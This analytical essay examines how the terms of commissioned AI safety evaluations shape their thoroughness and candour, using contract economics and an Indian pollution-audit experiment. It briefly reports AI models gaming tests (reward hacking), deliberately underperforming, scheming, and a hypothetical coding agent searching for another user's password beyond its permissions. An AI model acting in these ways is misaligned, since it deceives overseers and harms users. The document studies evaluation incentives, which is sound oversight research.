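# How fixed-scope contracts shape the quality and honesty of commissioned AI safety research

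## Fixed-scope contracts and who uses them for AI safety research

A fixed-scope research contract sets the question, what the researcher will deliver, the deadline and usually the price before the work begins. Governments buy evaluations of their programmes this way, drug makers buy clinical trials, and property developers buy the environmental studies they need for a building permit. AI companies now commission safety research from outside groups too, asking them to test a new model for dangerous abilities or to check the company's own tests. The companies often publish a summary when they release the model.

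The client is whoever commissions the research, and the assessor is the outside person or organisation that carries it out. The client normally has a stake in the answer. An AI company that pays for a safety test has usually spent a great deal on the model and has a launch date in mind. This raises two suspicions about the reports. One is that assessors favour the findings the client hopes for. The other is that they stop when the money runs out, even if they haven't examined everything they should. Fixed-scope terms could plausibly cause either problem, and a reform aimed at one may do nothing about the other.

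### What the parties agree on

The central part of the agreement is the scope of work, which describes the task. For a test of a model's hacking ability, the parties would specify which version of the model the assessor gets, which skills to test, what tools the model may use and whether its safeguards stay on. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that a report on such a test state the claim under examination, the exact system, the number of attempts and amount of computing power the model had, the methods used to draw out its abilities, and the checks on whether the result is valid. Somebody has to decide nearly all of those points before the test starts, and under a fixed-scope contract the parties decide many of them while negotiating the agreement.

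The deliverables are what the assessor must hand over, such as a report, a data file, or possibly a paragraph for the system card, the document a company publishes alongside a model. The deadline for a pre-release test usually depends on the launch date. At acceptance, the client confirms that the deliverables match the description and releases the money. If the parties draft the acceptance clause loosely, the client can withhold payment until the report's wording suits it. The fee is a lump sum or a series of instalments. Confidentiality terms cover what the assessor may reveal about the client's systems, and publication terms cover who may publish the findings and who may review them first.

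If the assessor finds something interesting outside the scope, either the two sides amend the contract, with additional payment and a new deadline, or the assessor pursues it at its own expense. Under an hourly contract, the client pays for time, so the assessor earns more by following an unexpected lead and is tempted to find more to do. Like a fixed-scope contract, a grant usually pays a fixed sum, but the researcher wrote the proposal and can generally change course and publish without asking. In the last common arrangement, no one pays a fee, and the company lends an assessor a model, documents or computing power, typically under a confidentiality agreement.

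| Arrangement | Pay | Who frames the question | What the assessor risks by displeasing the other side | Usual control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-scope contract | Set sum | The client, in most cases | The next contract | Depends on the contract; the client may hold a veto |
| Hourly contract | Rises with the hours | The client, who can redirect the work | The remaining hours and the next contract | Depends on the contract; the client may hold a veto |
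| Grant | Set sum | The researcher, within the funder's theme | The next grant | The researcher |
| Unpaid access | None | Either side, within what the access allows | Access to the next model | Depends on the access terms; the company may hold a veto |

### Four features that critics run together

People who distrust commissioned research often say that "the client paid for it", a phrase that covers at least four separate things. A fixed price is a fee that does not change with the hours the assessor works. A client-defined question is a research question, test or comparison that the client, rather than the assessor, chose. Repeat business means future contracts, or future access to models and data, that depend on the client's goodwill. An approval right is a contract term that lets the client decide whether, or in what form, the findings are published.

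The choice of question shapes the research before it begins, the fixed price affects it while it is under way, and the approval right matters once there is something to publish. The hope of repeat business can influence every stage, including how willing the assessor is to argue about the question.

In practice, an arrangement can have some of these four features without the others. A university team may take a fixed fee to answer a question the client wrote and keep full freedom to publish. A nonprofit that accepts no money has no fixed price, but it still depends on the company for access to the next model, so it can lose repeat business. An assessor may choose its own methods but need written permission to publish its findings. Anyone who wants to fix these contracts has to know which feature is causing the harm, because the remedies differ. A larger fee would help an assessor that ran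 out of paid days in the second week, but one whose client can veto publication needs a guaranteed right to publish.

### Superficial and confirmatory findings

The damage takes two forms. A superficial finding rests on too little work to detect the problem, whatever it concludes. A confirmatory finding favors what the client hoped to hear.

Two evaluations that OpenAI describes in its playbook show how extra work can move a result in either direction. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on simulated computer networks and raised the amount of text each model could read and write from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments in which models process text. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still climbing at the highest limit. Stopping at 10 million would have made the models look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were. METR, a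 nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete by themselves, first obtained a figure of roughly 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had gained some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and discounting those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Without the review, METR would have reported a figure about twice what the evidence supported. An assessor could skip the extra work in either case without wanting to please the client.

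In safety work, though, a superficial finding is easy to confuse with one tilted toward the client. A search for dangers that ends early usually finds nothing, which is also what the client would like to read. An outsider can therefore learn little from one reassuring report about which fault, if any, produced it. Telling the two apart takes a comparison. If the same assessor, with the same client, gets three times as long and the reassurance disappears, the first finding was superficial. If the hours stay the same and somebody else chooses and pays the assessor, a change in the results points to a tilt.

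A report can be tilted even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself. The company hires an assessor for three weeks to find out whether the agent ever works around the permissions its users give it, and limits the scope to 500 tasks, none longer than ten minutes. The assessor runs all 500, has two people read every log, and accurately reports that no task ran longer than ten minutes and that the agent never tried to exceed its permissions in any of them. But customers leave the agent running all day. During set-up, one of the assessor's engineers left it on over lunch and came back to find it searching for another user's password. The assessor left this out of the report because long runs were outside the scope and the deadline was close. The company's launch announcement then cites independent testing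 that found no violations.

The announcement is misleading because of the ten-minute limit. More hours on the same 500 tasks would not have changed that, since the work within the scope was careful. The company may have chosen the limit innocently, because short tasks are cheap to run and easy to score, but readers are equally misinformed either way.

### Who commissions AI safety assessments, and from whom

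The market for this work is small, and its clients are mostly the few companies that train the most advanced models. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how one of these companies commissions it. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates OpenAI's support for independent evaluations to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023 and sorts the company's collaborations into three forms.

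Independent evaluation is the form closest to the popular idea of an outside test. Outside teams use their own methods to judge a particular ability in an early version of a model. For GPT-5, the subjects included long stretches of autonomous work, scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend), planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. Testers in cybersecurity and biology received versions both with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's written-out reasoning. Access to the reasoning matters because a model may deliberately underperform in a test, and this may show only in its reasoning.

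In a methodology review, the assessor does less experimenting and more criticism. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve in biology or hacking. Few groups outside the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat this. OpenAI therefore gave outside assessors its methods and results and collected their recommendations over several weeks. It adopted some of them in its final procedure, recorded which ones, and explained why it declined the rest.

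The remaining form is expert probing. OpenAI gave biology specialists a model that refuses no request and let them try their own scenarios. The specialists then scored, in a structured survey, how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used these judgements in its release decisions for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and reported the exercise in the system cards.

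The three forms give outside assessors different amounts of freedom. In an independent evaluation, the company picks the area and the timing, and the outsiders pick the test. In a methodology review, the company has already chosen the question and run the experiment, and the outsiders can object to both but can't replace them. In a probing exercise, specialists invent their own scenarios and then answer the company's questionnaire, and the company writes up the result. All three can yield useful criticism, but only the independent evaluation gives outsiders much chance of finding a danger that nobody at the company had thought to look for.

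OpenAI names several assessors: METR; SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of virology; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and Irregular, a security company. It offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credit toward the cost of running its models, but some decline. METR, for example, takes no fee. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result. That rules out the crudest incentive, a bonus for a pass, but still allows all four of the features above. OpenAI praises "sustained relationships" with its assessors, which means repeat business, and it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it has released contain no price, deadline or acceptance terms, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these arrangements have a fixed price.

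Government institutes do not depend on fees from the companies whose models they test. UK AISI tests models from several companies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its testing partners in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and the parties have since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. These agreements let CAISI examine models before and after public release and carry out related research. State institutes still rely on the companies for early access where no law requires it, and they answer to governments with their own views about the industry.

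### The White House accord

Some companies already used outside assessment before six publicly promised it on 29 September 2026, when their heads or senior executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The six are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, one of CAISI's partners, did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the wording about models that hack into other systems followed disclosures of such incidents by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

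The companies committed to four layers of control. They are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works. They are also to engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). A committee of independent board members is to receive reports from all these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

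The commitment is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each of the six agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

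The auditor must establish whether controls work "as intended", which most naturally means as the company intends. A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they function as designed. Unless the auditor negotiates a wider scope, the client defines the audit's central question from the start. The hiring deadline also falls a month before the one for internal standards, so a company could sign the contract, and fix its scope, before it has settled the standards that its controls must meet. The four layers, as webindia123 reports them, include no rule on who qualifies as independent, how the auditor earns its fee, or whether anyone beyond the company's board will read the findings.

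### What older fields can contribute

AI evaluation is too new to show how its contracts affect its findings. Three older fields have for decades used the same basic arrangement, in which a party with a stake in the answer chooses and pays the outsider who provides it. A drug maker, called the sponsor, hires a contract research organisation (CRO) to run a trial. A developer hires consultants to write an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of a project's likely effects on its surroundings, and submits it to the authority that grants the permit. A ministry commissions an evaluation of its own programme.

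Each of the three also allows a check that is hard to make in AI. Teams with different funders have tested the same drugs, so researchers can compare results by funder. After developers build their roads and dams, anyone with instruments can measure whether the predicted effects occurred. Policy researchers have answered surveys about what their clients asked them to change.

Some effects found in drug trials probably run in the same direction in AI research, but the figures should not be carried over. One reason is that AI testing has less settled methods. Regulators and journals have argued for decades about how to run a fair drug trial, so a poor design stands out, while experts in AI testing are still working out the basics. OpenAI observes that the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and memory, can determine whether an ability shows up in a test. Two honest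 assessors may therefore reach opposite results, and one who skewed a test to please the client could go undetected. The same uncertainty may also prevent the client from predicting which design will produce a reassuring result.

AI assessors also have fewer potential clients than CROs do. A CRO that loses one drug maker can look for work from many others, but an assessor that falls out with a leading AI company loses a sizeable share of the available work, or of the models worth studying. The hope of repeat business could therefore influence assessors more than it does CROs. But assessors are also scarce, and six large companies have promised to find an auditor by the same New Year's Eve, so a good assessor can turn down bad terms.

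Secrecy is probably the largest difference between drug research and AI safety research. Once a drug is on sale, a sceptical laboratory can obtain it and run its own trial. Outsiders can't do this with an unreleased model, and even after launch the public doesn't get the version without safeguards or, usually, the full record of the model's reasoning. If a company refuses to approve a finding that relies on such material, there may be no second team able to discover the same thing. Companies also replace their models within months, so a correction that took ten years, as one did in medicine, would reach AI users long after the model was retired.

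## What economic theory predicts about effort, questions and repeat business

Economists have modelled most of the contract terms that critics of commissioned research fail to distinguish, though usually for prisons, construction, courts or bond ratings. Each model predicts how a self-interested assessor or client would respond to one term. The predictions differ by term, so researchers can test them separately against data.

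### A fixed price when the contract cannot describe good work

An assessor paid a fixed price keeps whatever it doesn't spend. This encourages efficiency, and it does no harm if the contract describes good work so exactly that the client can refuse anything less. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyzes what happens when nobody can write such a contract, using the example of a company that runs a prison for a set price. No contract can list everything that matters in a prison, so the company can hire fewer or cheaper guards without breaching it.

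In the model, the contractor puts some effort, e, into cutting costs and some effort, i, into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but lowers the value of the service by b(e), while improvement adds β(i) after its own costs. Someone who received all the benefits and bore all the harm would stop cutting where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, when one more unit of effort saves just enough to cover that effort and the lost quality. The contractor doesn't bear the lost quality, so it cuts too far, stopping only at c′(e) = 1. It also improves the service too little, because the client has to agree to pay for any improvement and the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore stops improving at ½β′(i) = 1.

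Suppose a contract requires an assessor to run 500 tasks and report how often a model breaks a rule. The assessor could have a cheap AI model read the logs instead of two people without breaching the contract. If the assessor thought of a better way to draw out the tested model's abilities, it would have to ask for more money first or cover the cost itself.

In Hart and colleagues' model, contractors always cost less than salaried employees, but the quality of their work can be higher or lower. An employee needs the employer's permission to cut a corner but also gains less from a good idea, since the employer can often keep the idea and replace the person who had it. Two of the model's assumptions are too optimistic for commissioned safety research. They are that the client can see poor quality, even if it couldn't prove it to a court, and that the client suffers from it. An AI company may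 never learn that nobody read the logs, and it may not want to find out if the report is reassuring.

Paying for measurable results can also draw effort away from work the client can't measure. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with teachers whose pay depends on test scores and who so have a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out. In one formal version, a builder divides his attention between something the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, and something she can't, such as care over details. If the care is essential, the best contract pays a flat sum, because a bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to move all his attention to the deadline. This result depends on the assumption that people enjoy work up to a point, do that much without extra pay, and are willing to divide the time as the client prefers.

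Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument partly supports the fixed fee, since a bonus for each completed task would draw more effort away from work that is hard to measure. But few fixed-scope contracts pay a plain flat sum. Payment depends on acceptance, so the client effectively pays for the parts it can count. An assessor short of time will run every listed task and spend less time on strange logs, which the contract doesn't mention. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could likewise buy 500 test runs at a fixed price and pay a separate team by the week to look for problems the runs would miss.

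### How many hours a fixed fee buys

A small calculation shows why raising the fee may not help. Take an assessor that cares only about money and accepts a fee F to look for a serious flaw in a model. Each hour costs it c, in wages and other work forgone. The flaw exists with probability q. After h hours, the chance of having missed it is e^(−kh), where k measures how productive the search is, so each hour finds a little less than the one before. If the assessor misses the flaw, it expects to lose L in refunds, lawsuits and lost custom. It chooses h to maximise

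F − ch − qLe^(−kh).

It stops when another hour would cost as much as it saves, at c = qLke^(−kh). Solving for the hours gives

h = ln(qLk/c)/k.

The fee no longer appears in the equation. If an hour costs $200, the chance of a flaw is 0.2 and k is 0.01, the number of hours depends on how much the assessor stands to lose.

| Expected loss from a missed flaw (L) | Hours worked | Chance of finding a flaw that exists | Chance that a clean report hides a flaw |
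|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 161 | 80% | 5% |
| $200,000 | 69 | 50% | 11% |
| $100,000 | 0 | 0% | 20% |

A profit-seeking assessor with $500,000 at stake works 161 hours whether the fee is $60,000 or $600,000, and keeps the difference. It turns the job down if the fee is below about $52,000, which covers the hours and the loss it still expects after working them. A higher fee does buy more work if the contract requires extra hours in return, or if the assessor is a nonprofit that spends its whole budget on the test.

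L, the assessor's expected loss from missing a flaw, depends on the chance that the miss is discovered. If exposure would cost the assessor $5 million, L is $500,000 when one missed flaw in ten comes to light, $200,000 when one in 25 does, and $100,000 when one in 50 does. A regulator that wants more careful work could therefore pay for backchecks, in which someone else repeats part of the measurement. The public would want still more work from the assessor, because a missed flaw can also harm other people. If that harm came to $50 million and the assessor had to bear it all, the same formula would give about 620 hours of work and almost certain detection.

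The formula doesn't include what the client hopes to hear, so it predicts shallow work rather than work that favours the client. Shallow work happens to produce good news when the job is to find flaws, but in other tests it errs in the opposite direction, as METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 did.

The assessor in the formula also cares more about money than most real ones do. Suppose its staff would willingly work 80 hours no matter how much money is at risk, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. With $100,000 at risk, the assessor now works 80 hours instead of none and finds 55 per cent of flaws, while with $500,000 at risk it still works 161 hours. Professional pride makes the most difference where penalties are weak, as they probably are in AI testing today.

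### When the work turns up something unexpected

The main alternative to a fixed price in construction is a cost-plus contract, under which the buyer repays the builder's costs and adds a fee. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, concluded that buyers do better with cost-plus when a project is complex. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, restate the argument simply. The buyer's plans may not cover everything that happens on site, in which case the parties have to change the design midway. A fixed price gives the builder a reason to keep costs down, but every change starts a negotiation that wastes time and money. Under cost-plus, the builder makes the change and bills the buyer. The buyer can reduce surprises by writing fuller plans, but this becomes expensive as projects grow more complex.

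Suppose a fixed price saves a client $20,000 and an unforeseen change costs it $100,000 in haggling and delay. The fixed price is worth having only if the chance of such a change is below one in five. Repeating a standard test on a new version of a model probably meets that condition, but searching for dangers that nobody has described yet probably doesn't, because the most valuable results are the unforeseen ones. In the earlier example of the coding agent left running over lunch, the assessor had found something important but had no paid time to pursue it. Fixed prices should therefore do little harm in routine testing and more in exploratory work.

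Private construction clients seem to choose this way. In Northern California between 1995 and 2000, they negotiated 44 per cent of their non-residential projects directly with a contractor, which usually means a cost-plus contract, and put only 18 per cent out to open bidding. Bajari and colleagues found that negotiation was more common for bigger and more complicated buildings. Public bodies, which procurement law pushes towards bidding, used open bidding for 97 per cent of their projects. The data don't include the form of the contract or how the buildings turned out, so they show what buyers prefer but not whether the buyers were right.

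Bidding can also discourage firms from pointing out mistakes. A builder who spots a mistake in the plans can bid low, win the job and profit when the client has to pay for the correction. An assessor that notices a scope is too narrow has the same reason to keep quiet until both sides have signed the contract.

*Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2000), an earlier version of the theory, extends the reasoning to work a buyer does for itself and finds that in-house production is better than contracting when the product is complex. An AI company's own staff can change direction faster than a contractor can, but they aren't independent. Embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a company for weeks or months with access to internal material, is a compromise between in-house work and contracting.

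### What a client gains by choosing the test

A client can influence the answer by choosing the test, even if the assessor is tireless and completely honest. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that this choice alone can benefit the client greatly. Its example is a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation but decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that needs a regulator's approval.

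In a simple example, a company has 100 AI systems that look alike from outside. The regulator knows that 30 are safe, and approves a system only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. It would approve none without a test and 30 with a perfect one. But the company can choose a test that passes all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 systems that pass are safe, so the regulator approves all 60. That is twice as many approvals as a perfect test would produce, and no report has to contain a false statement.

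The regulator knows exactly how lenient the test is, and why the company chose it. A pass still raises the probability of safety from 30 to 50 per cent, which satisfies the regulator's rule. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, requires only that the revised probabilities average out to the original one, and they do, since 60 systems at 50 per cent and 40 at zero average 30 per cent. Yet the test is useless to the regulator, because relying on it means wrongly approving 30 unsafe systems, which is as many errors as the regulator would make by rejecting everything, including the 30 safe systems.

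A stricter rule removes most of the company's gain. In this example, the company's highest possible approval rate is the prior divided by the required probability. If the regulator requires 90 per cent, the company can get only 33 systems in 100 approved, and its test can pass at most one unsafe system in 21.

The most persuasive test never fails a safe system, because a false alarm would lose the company an approval and gain it nothing. A fail therefore proves there is a problem, while a pass is only weak evidence of safety. Tests that clients choose should rarely raise false alarms and often miss real problems, a pattern researchers can look for. The ten-minute limit on the coding agent's tasks works roughly this way. An agent that tried to exceed its permissions within ten minutes would certainly have a problem, but one that behaved for ten minutes might still misbehave later.

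Readers who know that clients choose lenient tests can discount the results, which is a common but only partly reassuring reply to worries about commissioned research. Kamenica and Gentzkow's regulator discounts perfectly and still approves 30 unsafe systems. But if it took every pass at face value, the company could choose a test that every system passes and win approval for all 70 unsafe ones.

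Readers can do more than discount what they read. After the lenient test, the regulator is indifferent between approving and refusing the system, so even a little evidence of its own would be valuable. It could also announce that it will refuse any system whose safety remains in doubt. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this threat would force a fully informative test if the regulator could bind itself to it. But no test of an AI model is fully informative, so a government that followed this rule would refuse every system.

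The result also depends on the kind of decision. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobby group funds a study for a politician who sets a policy on a sliding scale. The group does best with either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely the policy it wants follows the facts, and a slanted study doesn't help it. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that industry-funded studies often do seem to favour industry. They suggest that if such studies serve the industry, readers may not be fully rational, sponsors may distort results afterwards, or the interests involved may differ from those in the example. The decision to release an AI model looks more like the yes-or-no verdict, where a slanted study does help the sponsor.

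Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to AI. The first is that the company knows how lenient each possible test is, but AI testing methods are often too unsettled for that. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the gain in their model is an upper bound, so a company that chose its test poorly would gain less. The second assumption is that neither side knows beforehand whether the system is safe. Most AI companies have already tested their own systems in private, and a suspicious reader could treat an oddly narrow scope as a sign that the company knows where the problems are.

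### When repeat business makes concealment pay

Repeat business gives the assessor a reason to favour the client even when it has the hours and chose the test itself. Let V be the profit it expects from the client's future contracts, and d the amount by which candour lowers its chance of getting them. Let p be the chance that a concealed finding comes to light, and P what exposure would cost. Concealment pays when

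dV > pP.

If future work is worth $1 million to an assessor and candour cuts the chance of getting it by 30 percentage points, candour has an expected cost of $300,000. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure and a $2 million penalty, concealment has an expected cost of $200,000, so a purely selfish assessor conceals. Doubling the chance of exposure raises that cost to $400,000 and makes candour the better choice. Having someone other than the client choose and pay the assessor also changes the calculation, and researchers tried this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

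An assessor with many clients has more to lose if it is caught concealing problems for one of them. Suppose each client is worth $1 million and exposure would drive all the others away. With ten clients, even a one-in-ten chance of exposure means an expected penalty of $900,000, three times the gain from concealment. With two clients, the expected penalty is only $100,000, and concealment is profitable. This protection depends on the other clients wanting an honest assessor. If they all want leniency, a reputation for candour loses business everywhere, however many clients the assessor has. AI assessors have few large clients, so they have less to lose from exposure, and those clients compete to launch similar products, so they may all want leniency.

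Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, face the same problem on a larger scale. They once earned their money from investors and now earn most of it from the companies that issue the debt. After the American housing crash, in which many top-rated mortgage investments failed, critics accused the agencies of lax ratings. The agencies replied that they would never endanger their reputation. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that defence in a model of a single agency and found that its incentive to be truthful weakens as more of its business comes from rating complex products. The agency may also repeatedly build a reputation with accurate ratings and then exploit it by collecting fees for inflated ones. A good record is therefore imperfect protection, because an assessor's endorsement is most valuable when everyone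 trusts the assessor. Mathis and colleagues recommend that agencies receive their fees through a platform instead of directly from the issuer.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds competition between agencies and distinguishes sophisticated investors, who allow for an agency's motives, from trusting investors, who take its ratings at face value. In the model, an agency privately learns something about an investment and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. The agency's reputation suffers if a highly rated investment later fails. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors are trusting and when the expected damage to reputation is small, both of which happen in a boom. They are also more likely to do so when the issuer is large or a repeat customer. An agency can become dependent on a few such customers. In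 one sample of subprime mortgage deals, which involve loans to borrowers with poor credit, 12 firms had arranged 80 per cent of the deals.

AI testing has several of these risk factors. Many people who read that independent experts tested a model cannot judge the test. A company may retire the model before anyone discovers what the assessor missed, and an assessor doing a new kind of test has no track record in it to protect. The important difference is that a credit rating agency in the economic model loses its fee if the issuer dislikes the rating, while a client under a fixed-scope contract with a fair acceptance clause owes the fee whatever the report concludes. The assessor can therefore lose only later work by being candid.

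Bolton and colleagues recommend an upfront fee of this kind. They show that, in their model, it removes the agency's incentive to inflate ratings, but they warn that it may also weaken the incentive to invest in accuracy. The same problem arose in the calculation of hours, because careful work only costs money once the fee is guaranteed. They therefore want regulators to oversee the agencies' methods too. Similarly, a reform that made AI assessors less eager to please could make them less careful unless somebody checked their work.

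More competition may not help either. Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies can serve investors worse than one, because an issuer can collect two ratings and publish the higher. Cole and Cooley (2014) view the industry more favourably. In *Rating Agencies*, they argue that reputation keeps the ratings themselves sound, and that the problem is that buyers need not reveal them.

### Approval rights and the reports nobody sees

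An approval right lets a client in AI safety research choose which reports to publish. Suppose an honest assessor's test wrongly passes one unsafe system in five. If a company privately commissions three independent tests of an unsafe system and publishes only the best result, it will have a pass to publish 49 per cent of the time, even though every assessor worked honestly and the published report is accurate.

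This works only if readers don't know about the other two tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when readers know which test a client commissioned and can verify whatever it publishes, the client gains nothing from being free to withhold results, because readers treat silence as bad news. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* deals with the harder case, in which investors can't tell which agencies an issuer approached. A public list of every test a company commissions, made before the results come in, would therefore remove much of the value of a veto.

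A client may also be able to change what the report concludes. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a leader who designs an official report for a central bank to publish. Sometimes the bank releases the report as designed, and sometimes it gives in and releases whatever message the leader wants. A firm deciding how much to invest can't tell which happened.

The possibility of altering reports also changes the example of the 100 systems. If the company can turn a fail into a pass one time in ten, and the regulator knows this, the company has to choose a stricter test for a pass to remain persuasive. The test can pass only about 37 per cent of the unsafe systems, instead of 43. If the company can overturn more than three fails in seven, no test is strict enough, and the regulator ignores every pass and approves nothing. A company facing well-informed readers would then be better off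 giving up the right to alter reports, and one that keeps it may be counting on readers not knowing about it.

### Clients who want the truth

A client also has reasons to want an accurate answer before launch, not just the good news assumed so far, because releasing a dangerous model may bring lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. It may also use the findings to repair the model. Such a client would choose a demanding test, pay for the discovery of problems and rehire the assessor that found them, so repeat business would reward candour.

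A company may want the truth for its engineers and a reassuring summary for everyone else. In that case, the assessor has no reason to soften its private report, and any bias should appear in what the company publishes. Comparing the two would show whether the company is avoiding bad findings itself or only keeping them from others, but few outsiders can make that comparison.

The predictions for the four contract terms call for different evidence.

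| Contract term | Prediction | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Less work and more errors, which need not favour the client; the most harm in exploratory research | Same client and question, with a different basis of pay or more frequent backchecks |
| Client-defined question | Accurate reports on lenient tests; a fail means more than a pass | Same system, with a test that someone else chooses |
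| Repeat business | Findings that favour the client, especially when the assessor has few clients and little fear of exposure | Same task, with someone else hiring and paying the assessor |
| Approval right | Published findings more favourable than unpublished ones, when readers can't tell what is missing | Every report the client commissioned against those it released |

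## Experiments that changed who hires and pays the assessor

If the hope of repeat business biases an assessor's findings, the bias should shrink when someone other than the client hires the assessor. Economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they stopped factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Psychologists have run smaller experiments in which forensic experts and financial auditors received the same material but believed they were working for different clients.

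### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit an environmental audit every year. For the plants in the experiment, this meant choosing and paying a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured what came out of the chimney and the waste pipe. The firm sent its report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and gave them only a formal review, even though the rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to work.

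Low prices may explain this. Plants that hired their own auditors paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), and people in the trade told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Yet a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees at the regulator's sampling rates. An auditor who charged the going price and took every sample would usually have lost money. The plants had no reason to pay more, because they needed a report that showed compliance and an auditor could write one without measuring anything.

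The researchers began with 633 plants that seemed to fall under the audit rule, randomly assigned half of them to a reformed system, and then removed the plants in both groups that turned out to be exempt. That left 233 plants in the reformed system and 240 in the ordinary one. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
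| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, averaging about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the readings | In effect, nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 per cent |
| What the auditor measured | Pollutants listed in the regulations | The same |
| Who received the report | The plant and the regulator | The same |

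College staff did the backchecks unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of ordinary plants so the researchers could compare the two systems.

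At the ordinary plants, the auditors had invented many of their figures. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit and put 73 per cent just below it, at 75 to 100 per cent of the permitted amount. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than the colleges' to show compliance. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit took less work than documenting a very low one. The reports were both superficial and confirmatory, because the auditors skipped the work and supplied the figures their clients needed.

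The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, and removed nearly 70 per cent of the understatement of pollution levels. Some false reporting remained. The assigned auditors still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 per cent in that range.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't simply reflect better firms joining the scheme, or the extra income, which firms could have spent on careful work for all their plants. When Duflo and colleagues repeated the within-firm comparison using the gap between each auditor's reading and the college's, the estimate was in the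 same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower on average. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few ordinary plants with extreme readings account for part of the average, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern, since plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

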